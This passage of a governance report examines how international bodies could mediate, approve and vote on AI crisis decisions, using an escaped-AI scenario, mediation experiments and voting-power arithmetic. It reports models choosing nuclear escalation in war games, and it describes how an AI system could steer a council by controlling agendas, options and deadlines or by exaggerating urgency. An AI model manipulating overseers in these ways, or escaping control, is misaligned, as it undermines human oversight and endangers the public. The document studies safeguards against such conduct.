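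| AI arbitration | Models that can do basic versions of the reading and reasoning | A way to prove neutrality, and to weigh conflicting evidence about events in the physical world |
| Confidential monitoring | A design sketch, with legal and financial audits as possible early uses | Very high reliability, and proof that the auditor cannot leak or keep data |

The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* that only a handful of projects are building tools of this kind. The British government's research agency ARIA plans to fund some of the groundwork. Its *Scaling trust programme thesis* lists open-source tools, basic research on how AI agents can coordinate securely, and an arena in which anyone can test the results.

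The tools could also concentrate power. Forethought warns that confidential coordination would help companies collude and small groups plot coups. In a treaty body, two large members could use the mediator to settle a matter privately before the others heard of it. A rule that every member sees the final terms of any deal would limit this without revealing what each side told the mediator in confidence.

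### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment on AI mediation appeared in *Science* in October 2024. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Altogether 5,734 people in Britain took part. A typical group had five members and worked as follows:

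1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election with these predicted rankings.
3. The members ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to draft new statements, and the members ranked those.

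To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six in which one randomly chosen member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing popular statements. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The mediators were trained for the task but were not professionals, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced diplomat.

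The machine also brought opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups, whose members read each other's opinions without a mediator. But opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so mediation may have mattered more than the AI.

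Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. In a separate online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused the changes in opinion.

Treaty negotiations would be a much harder test, because the participants wrote as private individuals with little reason to lie, while diplomats have instructions, secrets and rivals. The machine also did not check facts. It searched for statements that people would endorse, and all ten governments might endorse a plan that leaves several copies of the escaped system running.

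Later work has mostly concerned scale and purpose. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can easily tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that the AI invented. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, merging the tables' statements in groups of ten, and then merging the ten results. This would produce 111 short summaries that people could check one by one, though the idea still needs testing.

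Critics doubt that a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the view of a scholar named Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to argue matters out for themselves. In a crisis council, a persistent objection may be the most useful thing anyone says, and a joint statement could hide it. *Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate for participants, who otherwise still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. That would save time, but governments would see only the outcome of the debate between their AI representatives.

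Mediators between countries also have to notice when a conversation is going wrong. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tested language models on conversations in which people from different cultures came into conflict. The models identified the turn at which the conflict began less than 33% of the time, partly because they relied on a remark's position in the conversation rather than its meaning. An AI system may therefore be poor at chairing a meeting even if it is good at drafting texts.

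### AI advice in crises

Military staffs already use AI to prepare decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets. A unit of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the recent American war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. People still made the decisions, but a team of 20 has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

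We do not know how today's models would behave as crisis advisers, and the simulations so far are worrying. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

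Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that involved some kind of concession. Their actions matched their announced intentions about 70% of the time.

We cannot tell from Payne's experiment whether human leaders would have done better, because no people played the same games. The models were also playing rulers who wanted to win, and the same model might behave differently if a council asked it for a balanced list of options. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne summarises, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in how the scenario was described affected the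 models' choices.

For an institution that uses AI to propose options, the failure to make concessions may matter more than the nuclear strikes. A council would probably notice if an AI system recommended a nuclear attack, but it might miss the lack of any compromise in a list of five sensible-looking measures.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Either error could undermine a rule requiring a person to approve every important action.

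Kahn and colleagues measured the first kind of error among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, some of it wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

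Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the easier trials, even though they could check it against a guide. The cadets were less prone to this bias and, overall, changed their answers only a little more than half as often as the public. They switched nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested, which is a roughly sensible response. Whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst made little difference in either group, so people may defer to AI partly because they defer to advisers in general.

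Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain their results, but there are other possible explanations. In the practice rounds, before any advice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, so the cadets had less reason to change their minds. The cadets also took the test in 2025, after chatbots had become common, while the public took it in 2022. The experiment is some reason to hope that officials can learn to resist bad advice, but it doesn't show that training is enough.

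The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. An official would face a similar obstacle if approving a shutdown recommended by an AI took one click but rejecting it required a two-page memo.

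*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while experts doing tasks similar to their own work showed much weaker bias or none. An inspectorate staffed by engineers may therefore be less prone to the bias than a council of ambassadors who vote on technical evidence outside their expertise.

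People may also become worse at supervising an AI system as it improves. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system is right in 990 of 1,000 recommendations. An official who approves all of them will be right 99% of the time and may look efficient for years, but will let through all ten mistakes.

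Wrongly rejecting a system's judgment can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result. Requiring officials to distrust the AI would therefore be no safer than requiring them to trust it. They need a way to find out whether the AI's judgment or their own is right in each case.

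### How approval can become a formality

Even an attentive and unbiased official can only choose among the options presented, using the evidence provided, before the deadline. An AI system that controls the options, evidence and deadline can therefore determine much of the outcome without having the authority to decide.

The order of votes can be enough. Suppose three countries must choose between cutting network links, seizing servers and waiting in order to trace more copies. Their preferences are as follows:

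| Country | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cut | Seize | Wait |
| B | Seize | Wait | Cut |
| C | Wait | Cut | Seize |

The council votes on two options at a time, and the winner meets the third. A and C prefer cutting to seizing, A and B prefer seizing to waiting, and B and C prefer waiting to cutting. If the first vote is between cutting and seizing, cutting wins and then loses to waiting. If the council starts with seizing and waiting, cutting wins in the end. If it starts with waiting and cutting, seizing wins. An AI system that knew the countries' preferences and drafted the agenda could therefore produce any of the three outcomes by choosing which vote came first, even though people cast every vote freely and honestly.

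The choice of options to vote on has a similar effect. Tessler and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that counting votes fairly does not help people who feel none of the candidate statements represents them. The original Habermas Machine avoided exact duplicates but had no other mechanism designed to make its candidate statements diverse.

AI suggestions can also change which subjects people think about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) compared essays from 1,290 writing sessions in which people wrote either alone or with an AI assistant that made positive or critical suggestions about the topic. People who had an assistant covered a narrower and systematically different set of subjects, even though they were free to reject every suggestion. A government is likewise free to ignore an AI-written briefing, but it might never ask about a danger that the briefing leaves out.

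Deadlines can push a decision towards action or inaction. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, although the scenarios also differed in other ways. People under time pressure may accept whatever recommendation they are given. If an AI system estimates that copies of the escaped system will reach the power network in two hours, that estimate effectively limits how long a council can debate, and a council that cannot check it has partly lost control of its own timetable.

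All of this could happen without a hostile AI system. A system that has learned to produce briefings that readers approve quickly might drop awkward options because they slow readers down.

### Making approval count

One remedy is to give the council a separate briefing before it votes, prepared by people who have access to the raw data and have not read the AI's version. Existing democratic bodies do something similar. Tessler and colleagues note that deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discuss an issue before answering a survey, give everyone balanced briefing materials, and that Ireland's Citizens' Assembly hears experts with a range of views. These examples show that the remedy is practical, but not how often a second briefing would catch an AI system's error. Two briefings from the same underlying model could also share a mistake.

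The council could deal with missing options by requiring every AI recommendation to come with at least one compromise, an option to do nothing for now, and an option that people wrote without the AI. Any member could add another. Payne's results suggest that the compromise has to be compulsory, because the models never chose one. This evidence is indirect, however, since the models in those games did not have to draw up a list of options for a council. Staff or an AI system could satisfy the rule with alternatives so bad that only the favoured option looks reasonable. Letting the member most opposed to the recommendation write one of the alternatives would make this harder.

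Council members could also write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. This would leave a record of how often the AI changed their minds and whether the AI was right. It would not remove automation bias, because some participants in the aircraft experiment switched to a wrong answer even after giving their own. Every participant answered first, so the experiment cannot show how much doing so helped.

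Checking the AI has to be easier than it usually is. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people think critically about an AI system's output and verify it independently. Explanations alone can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially with people who know little about AI. For a proposed shutdown, the screen could show the raw traffic records and require the official to confirm two facts from them before the approval button works. Rejecting the proposal should take no more effort than approving it.

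A different AI system could help by looking for flaws. In a 2022 experiment that Tessler and colleagues describe, people given AI-written criticisms found more faults in text summaries than people without them. Secret intelligence about a data centre is harder to check than a summary, and the AI critic may also be wrong, so it should point to evidence that an official can look up rather than give a verdict.

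An institution could measure how well its officials catch the AI's errors by planting false recommendations in exercises. If staff plant 20 over a year and officials approve eight, human approval catches about 60% of errors of that kind. The estimate would be rough with so few cases, and officials might behave differently in a real emergency. But members could still discuss the result and lower the AI's level of delegation if officials missed too many errors.

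The council should control the deadline for its decision. The AI system may estimate how much time is left, but a person should set the time of the vote, and members should be able to see the assumptions behind the estimate. If time runs out before the council has decided, only temporary measures from the approved list should take effect. An AI system that exaggerated the urgency could then trigger a six-hour pause, but it could not have a data centre destroyed without the council's decision.

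## Allocating seats and votes

A council that makes the final decision needs members and a rule for counting their votes. Suppose the ten governments hunting the escaped AI system vote on whether one of them must cut off a large computing cluster. Eight vote yes, and they represent 55% of the ten countries' combined population. The two that vote no pay 70% of the budget.

Different voting rules can produce different results even when no government changes its position. Suppose eight countries support a proposal and two oppose it. With one vote per country, the proposal passes. If votes are allocated by money, it fails with 30% in favor and 70% against. If votes are allocated by population, it passes with 55%, but it fails if it needs both 55% of the countries and 65% of the population. It also fails if either opponent has a permanent seat with a veto.

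### Five ways to share out votes

| Votes follow | Example | Usual rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statehood | UN General Assembly, 193 members | Simple majority | Small states can outvote those whose cooperation is essential |
| Money | International Monetary Fund (IMF), 191 members | Majority of weighted votes, and up to 85% for the largest decisions | Poor countries have little say |
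| Population | One half of the EU's rule | 65% of the EU's population | Worldwide, India and China would have about 35% of the votes and the United States 4% |
| Statehood and population together | Council of the EU, 27 members | 55% of members with 65% of the population | A proposal can fail in two ways |
| Permanent seats | UN Security Council, 15 members | Nine votes, with none of the five permanent members against | Frequent deadlock |

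Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note, cites a dataset of 266 organisations from the decades after the Second World War. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Unanimity makes joining safe, because the other members cannot outvote a state, but it slows decisions. Majority voting is faster, but powerful states hesitate to join a body that can outvote them. Weighted votes attract powerful states but give weaker ones less protection.

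The UN's founders dealt with this problem by giving the two main bodies different powers. Powerful states expected to lose votes in the General Assembly, so they made sure its resolutions would not bind them. They insisted on vetoes in the Security Council, whose decisions do bind them. In return, smaller states insisted on a high threshold for passing decisions there. Even when all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four of the ten elected members, so seven elected members can block a decision together.

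In the EU, a proposal needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population. A proposal that misses the population target still passes unless at least four governments vote against it, so the three largest countries cannot block it alone. But EU members kept unanimity for tax and security. If countries with such close ties will not let a majority outvote them on security, the United States and China are unlikely to accept being outvoted in a new AI body.

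The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, groups the states on its council by interest. The largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in mining and the exporters have four seats each, and a larger group consists mainly of developing countries. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the whole council and fails if a majority of any group opposes it, so three of the four largest investors can block a decision. The United States wanted weighted votes instead and never joined.

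Posner and Sykes (2014) argue in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* that every major voting system is unsatisfactory, mainly because it is hard to design a rule that is efficient and also protects members' legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which the amount a member spends rises with the square of the number of votes it casts. For instance, if each country received 100 points a year, one vote would use 1 point, five would use 25 and ten would use 100. A country could cast ten votes on the one proposal that threatens its hospitals, or five votes on each of four proposals. Posner and Sykes concede that the method may be too new or unusual for governments to adopt yet.

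### Voting weight and voting power

A member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power to change a result. Political scientist Autumn Lockwood Payton notes that many studies have examined this difference and traces them to work by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik in 1954 and John Banzhaf in 1965.

To find a member's Banzhaf index, list every combination of yes and no votes that the other members could cast. Then count the combinations in which this member's vote would change the result, and divide by the total. With n members there are 2^(n−1) combinations to check. (Some writers rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.)

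Suppose A has 50% of the votes, B has 49% and C has 1%, and a proposal needs more than half. B's vote matters in one of four cases:

- A and C both vote yes: they have 51%, so the proposal passes whatever B does.
- A votes yes and C votes no: B decides.
- A votes no and C votes yes: B and C have only 50% together, so the proposal fails anyway.
- A and C both vote no: the proposal fails anyway.

B's index is therefore 25%. C's index is also 25%, because C decides when A votes yes and B votes no. The table also gives the results for a two-thirds threshold.

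| Member | Share of votes | Power if more than half is enough | Power if two thirds are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| B | 49% | 25% | 50% |
| C | 1% | 25% | 0% |

A higher threshold doubles B's power and makes C irrelevant, even though no member's votes have changed. Small members should therefore examine the threshold as closely as their own share of the votes.

The gap between votes and power would be even larger at ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, if it decided by simple majority. The EU has 45.6% of the votes, while China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1% each. The EU would need only one partner for a majority and would lose only if all six opposed it. Its vote would be decisive in 62 of the 64 ways the other members could vote (97%), and each partner's vote in 2 of 64 (3%). The EU would therefore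 have 31 times the power of the United States with five times the votes. In practice, ITER requires unanimity on its budget, its director and many other matters, which gives all seven members equal power over them.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but governments often vote in blocs. If B and C in the first example always voted together, A's power under the majority rule would drop from 75% to 50%. The index is therefore better for checking what a rule makes possible than for predicting how a council will vote.

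### The IMF's 85% rule

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble. A member's votes depend mostly on its quota, the amount it must contribute, which follows a formula based on the size and openness of its economy. Each member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. According to the IMF, basic votes make up 5.502% of all votes. Split equally among 191 members, they give even the smallest member about 0.03% of the total.

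Changes to quotas or to the IMF's founding articles need 85% of the votes. The United States has roughly 16%, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions*, so it can block a change alone. Japan had 6.16% and China 6.09% in April 2017, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). Each had more than a third as many votes as the United States, but they could not block a change even together.

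This rule makes the veto hard to take away, because a country that would lose from a change in vote shares must consent to it. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to give emerging economies more weight. Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explains that key parts of the package needed approval from three fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes. The US Congress took more than five years to approve the package, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*.

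The next increase has also stalled. In December 2023 governors with 92.86% of the votes supported raising every quota by half. By October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had formally consented, too few for the increase to take effect, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). The US Congress had still not approved it in April 2026. The increase would not redistribute votes. Brazil wants the following review to do so, but the countries with the most power do not want to give any up, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026).

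The delay could be a bigger problem for an AI body than for a lender. If vote shares reflected countries' computing power in the founding year, they might be badly out of date within a few years, and the countries that benefited could refuse to update them. A treaty could avoid this by requiring the shares to be recalculated automatically or to expire.

### How Intelsat shared votes

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, managed to reduce its largest member's share. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. The United States had the technology to build a network alone, but it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory.

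Votes followed each country's expected use of the network, which the founders estimated from international telephone calls. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. It started with 60.1% of the votes. New members could receive at most 17% between them, with every founder giving up votes in proportion. Forethought puts the lowest possible US share at 50.5%. (Cutting 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so one of the published figures is probably slightly off.)

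If a simple majority had decided everything, the United States would have had a Banzhaf index of 100% and every other member zero. The allies' influence came from a list of fourteen important decisions that required the US votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. For decisions on the budget, contracts, launches and types of satellite equipment, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

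The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they could not build a rival system, and partly because the agreement was temporary. It obliged the United States to convene talks on a permanent one, and everyone expected the American technological lead to have shrunk by then. The talks began in 1969 and produced new rules that took effect in 1973. These capped the US share at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the network, and transferred management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself by 1979.

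A 40% share was still enough to deny the other members a two-thirds majority. But under the new rules, a substantive decision could also pass if all but three members of the board supported it, whatever their voting weight. The United States therefore now needed at least three other members to withhold their support if it wanted to block a decision.

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for getting a dominant country to accept limits, but the United States expected to need control mainly for early decisions, such as the choice of satellite. Forethought points out that if American dominance in AI grows over time, the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

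### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill applies this model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Several governments would own a project to build AGI and hire one or more companies to do the work. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips.

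Votes would follow equity, meaning shares in the project:

| Holder | Equity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion |
| Non-member countries in good standing | 10% | Half divided equally among countries, half by population |
| Non-founding members | 23% | Sold in stages to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries may vote |

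A country is in good standing if it has agreed not to train frontier models and has not attacked members. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each would have just under 2%.

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought explains in its introduction to the series that this is deliberate. Other countries would have meaningful influence over a few decisions and leave daily operations to the United States, which should make the plan more acceptable in Washington and less bureaucratic. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing the values the AI should follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

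The two-thirds vote works as intended if all the equity carries votes. The United States then has 52% of the votes and needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach the required 66.7%. With the support of all eight other founders, it has 67%. If one founder with an average share withholds its support, the United States has about 65% and must find support elsewhere.

But companies may buy some or all of the 23%, and their shares carry no votes. If they buy all of it, only 77% of the equity carries votes, and the United States, with 52% of the equity, has 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. It could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone.

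How easily this could happen depends partly on whether the 10% of equity set aside for non-members carries votes. The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves this unclear. It makes vote shares proportional to equity and expressly denies votes only to companies and individuals who hold equity, which suggests that the reserved equity does carry votes. However, it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, while non-members receive a fraction of the profits.

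| Who buys the 23%? | Does the reserved 10% vote? | US share of votes | US and eight other founders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 100% |

The United States has at least two thirds of the votes whenever 78% or less of the equity carries votes, because its 52% share is two thirds of 78%. Other countries can prevent this by buying a little over 1% of the project if the reserved equity carries votes, or more than 11% if it doesn't. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project sold its equity at a total value of $1 trillion, keeping the United States below two thirds would cost other countries about $10 billion in the first case and about $110 billion in the second. Since the project would sell the 23% in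 stages, the United States might also start above two thirds, unless unsold shares count in the total.

Once the United States has two thirds of the votes, only the other eight founders can restrain it on major decisions, because it needs the support of five of them. Its four Five Eyes partners and any one of the four chip-making countries would be enough, so the chip-making countries could block a decision only by acting together. The US Banzhaf index is 36%, because at least five of the eight agree in 93 of the 256 possible combinations of their votes. Each smaller founder decides the result in 35 of 256 cases, or 14%. Everyone else, including countries that bought equity, has no voting power on these decisions.

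The draft treaty in the appendix lacks even this restraint. The main proposal includes the rule about two thirds of the founders, but the appendix requires only two thirds of the vote share. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States could then decide everything alone. The appendix's list of major decisions is also longer and includes changes to the treaty, enforcement, the choice of company and whether a non-member is in good standing. The omission is probably an oversight in a note that MacAskill calls a work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". Negotiators could fix it by adding the founders' rule to the treaty and requiring two thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares.

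The proposal also contains kill switches and divided model weights, which are meant to restrain the United States if it ignores a vote.

As with Intelsat, the arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the smaller members might then be negotiating with a country that already had AGI on its territory. Unlike Intelsat's European members, who could expect to catch up before their talks began, they could not count on doing so.

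### Two members and a consensus rule

Under Article III of the MIRI draft treaty, only the United States and China have seats on the council, which adopts the budget, approves inspections at short notice and appoints the head of the technical body. Votes are not weighted. Every proactive decision needs consensus, and if the members disagree, things stay as they are. The council can invite other parties to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they do not vote.

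This arrangement gives the United States and China a Banzhaf index of 50% each and all other parties zero. Scher and colleagues argue that it reflects current power, since most frontier AI development happens in those two countries, and that the agreement is easier to change when fewer countries have to consent. They expect that other countries with significant power over AI may join the council.

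Under the consensus rule, adding members reduces the power of existing ones and makes proposals harder to pass. If Britain, France and Russia joined the council with full rights and all governments voted at random, each member's vote would matter only when the other four voted yes, which is one case in 16. Each original member's power would fall from 50% to about 6%, and the share of proposals that passed would fall from one in four to one in 32. Real governments would agree far more often than that, but Washington and Beijing might still prefer guests to new members for these reasons.

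Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but neither proposal gives it a leading role. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, but would let it join later. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement on AI would subject Taiwan's chip industry to rules that Taiwan had no vote on.

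### Feasibility against legitimacy

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have less than a tenth of the world's population but would own two thirds of the project. The two council members in MIRI's proposal have a larger population, but the EU, India, Africa and Latin America would have no vote. An escaped AI system or a badly judged shutdown could harm people in all of these places.

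MacAskill calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to have any meaningful international control. He thinks the likely alternative is that the United States dominates AI by itself or through its companies. Non-members would at least receive equity, limited access to the models and a promise to respect their sovereignty.

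Most countries would receive little equity. If all 184 UN members outside the founding group were in good standing and none had joined, a country with 1% of their combined population would receive about 0.08% of the project. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so the free equity would not bring a seat. The project's voters would also decide which countries were in good standing. A government that criticised the project could therefore lose its equity and its AI trade, with little or no say in the decision. The promise about sovereignty would also depend on the countries that made it keeping their word.

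Scher and colleagues address whether an agreement is feasible by pointing to the two countries it could not work without. They expect most other states to join for security and access to computing once they understand the danger, and they mention sanctions for those that need a stronger incentive. A country that joined because of sanctions would have legally consented, but it might cooperate only as far as inspectors could check.

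The IMF's example suggests that complaints about unequal votes can continue for decades. Finance ministers from BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, have jointly demanded a new distribution of the IMF's voting rights, according to TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms*. China's stake in the World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, is around 6%, less than half of what an economic formula would give it, according to The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*. US and other Western officials reply that there is no consensus on a new distribution and that China lacks transparency. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, predict that people will see the IMF's 2028 review as illegitimate if it leaves vote shares unchanged.

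China and Brazil have stayed in the IMF despite these complaints, but a country can tolerate a small vote at a lender it rarely needs, as Brazil and India do. It may be less willing to accept one at a body that can stop its companies from training AI. China would have particular reason to refuse MacAskill's plan. Even if it bought the whole 23%, it would lack the third of the votes needed to block a major decision, and it would not count as a founder. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. The MIRI draft avoids that problem by making China an equal of the United States, but the two must then agree on every new step.

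Some evidence suggests that weighted votes keep the United States involved. GZERO Media reported that the Trump administration withdrew from 66 international bodies but stayed in the IMF, where the United States has enough votes for a veto. The Seabed Authority refused weighted votes, and the United States never joined. These two cases do not prove much, and the IMF is useful to Washington for other reasons, such as supporting allies in financial trouble.

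The IMF also made concessions that no vote required. Under US pressure, it reduced its work on climate and gender and appointed the former chief of staff of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to its second-highest post. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, quotes Bessent still pressing the IMF and the World Bank to change. An AI body that depended on its largest member for computing power would be at least as vulnerable to such pressure.

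As a compromise, countries outside MacAskill's founding group could have a say on a few major decisions. For example, they could elect nine representatives, five of whom would have to agree before the project released a model's weights, changed the treaty or declared a country no longer in good standing. If the United States already had two thirds of the votes, its Banzhaf index on these decisions would fall from 36% to 18%, and each representative's would rise from zero to about 5%. If everyone voted at random, the requirement would halve the number of proposals that pass.

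That would be acceptable for decisions that can wait, and the six-hour pause of a dangerous cluster would not need the representatives' approval. Persuading the United States would be harder, as it refused to join the Seabed Authority over a similar system of groups. Its allies would have the best chance of winning such a concession before the project began, while the United States still needed their chip-making equipment and researchers.

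## Placing vetoes so that they stop abuse without blocking rescue

A veto protects people only when it is safe to do nothing. Requiring nine more countries to agree before a model's weights are released would make releases rarer, and nobody would be in danger while the countries argued. The same requirement could be disastrous if the council were voting on whether to cut off a cluster running a copy of an escaped AI system, because the copy would keep working during the argument.

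### How vetoes narrow the choice

The standard theory of vetoes comes from political science. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares governments by their capacity to change policy. It defines the winset as the set of proposals that every veto player would prefer to the existing policy. The smaller the winset, the harder the policy is to change.

Suppose a council is deciding how long to pause a cluster that is now running. Country A would most like a pause of 10 hours, B 6 hours and C 2 hours, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own ideal. A would therefore accept any pause shorter than 20 hours, because 19 hours is nine away from its ideal while no pause at all is ten away. The room for agreement depends on who has a veto:

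- If A decides alone, any pause of less than 20 hours is possible.
- If B must also agree, the pause has to be shorter than 12 hours.
- If C must agree too, it has to be shorter than 4 hours.
- If D, which wants no pause, must agree as well, nothing passes.

An extra veto player does not always make agreement harder. If a country that wanted eight hours joined A, B and C, the limit would still be four hours, because the newcomer would accept anything up to 16. Tsebelis proves that adding a veto player can only shrink the winset or leave it unchanged. The same holds when a veto player moves further from the others. If C wanted one hour instead of two, the limit would fall from four hours to two.

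By contrast, Tsebelis finds that disagreement among the members of a single veto player may leave more room for change if they decide by majority vote. A council seat that several quarrelling governments share could therefore be easier to win over than a seat that one government holds.

Tsebelis takes no general view on whether policy should be hard to change. Stability is valuable when the existing policy is worth protecting, as with civil rights, and harmful when the policy is bad or an outside shock has upset a good one. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* reports that scholars generally expect countries with more veto players to be better at keeping commitments and worse at adapting. Members of an AI body would want it to keep its commitments and also to adapt. For example, a government that hands over a register of its AI chips wants a firm promise that the council will not confiscate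 the chips, but it also wants the council to react when a model escapes.

Tsebelis adds that a system must be able to act when inaction would lead to something worse than the existing policy. The ten governments hunting the escaped AI system are in this position, because the number of copies grows while they talk.

The default can also get worse while the rules stay the same. Scher and colleagues argue that their draft treaty would resist short-term pressure to relax its limits because the United States and China would both have to agree to any change. But either country could also block a stricter limit. Since training methods keep improving, a veto that kept the limit at the same number would in effect weaken it.

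### Nine members and a threshold

A k-of-n rule requires the consent of at least k out of n members, and simple arithmetic shows how much the choice of k matters. Suppose a council has nine members. Each approves a justified action with a probability of 0.9 and an unjustified one with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. If p is the probability that one member approves, the chance that the action passes is given by the binomial formula:

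P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), added up for i = k, k + 1, …, n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. For example, there are 84 ways to choose six members out of nine, so the chance that exactly six approve a justified action is 84 × 0.9^6 × 0.1^3, or about 4.5%. Adding the chances of exactly seven (17.2%), eight (38.7%) and nine (38.7%) gives about a 99% chance that a justified action passes under a six-of-nine rule.

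| Approvals needed out of nine | Justified action passes | Unjustified action passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost always | 61% |
| 3 | Almost always | 5.3% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 99% | 0.006% |
| 7 | 95% | 0.0003% |
| 9 | 39% | One in a billion |

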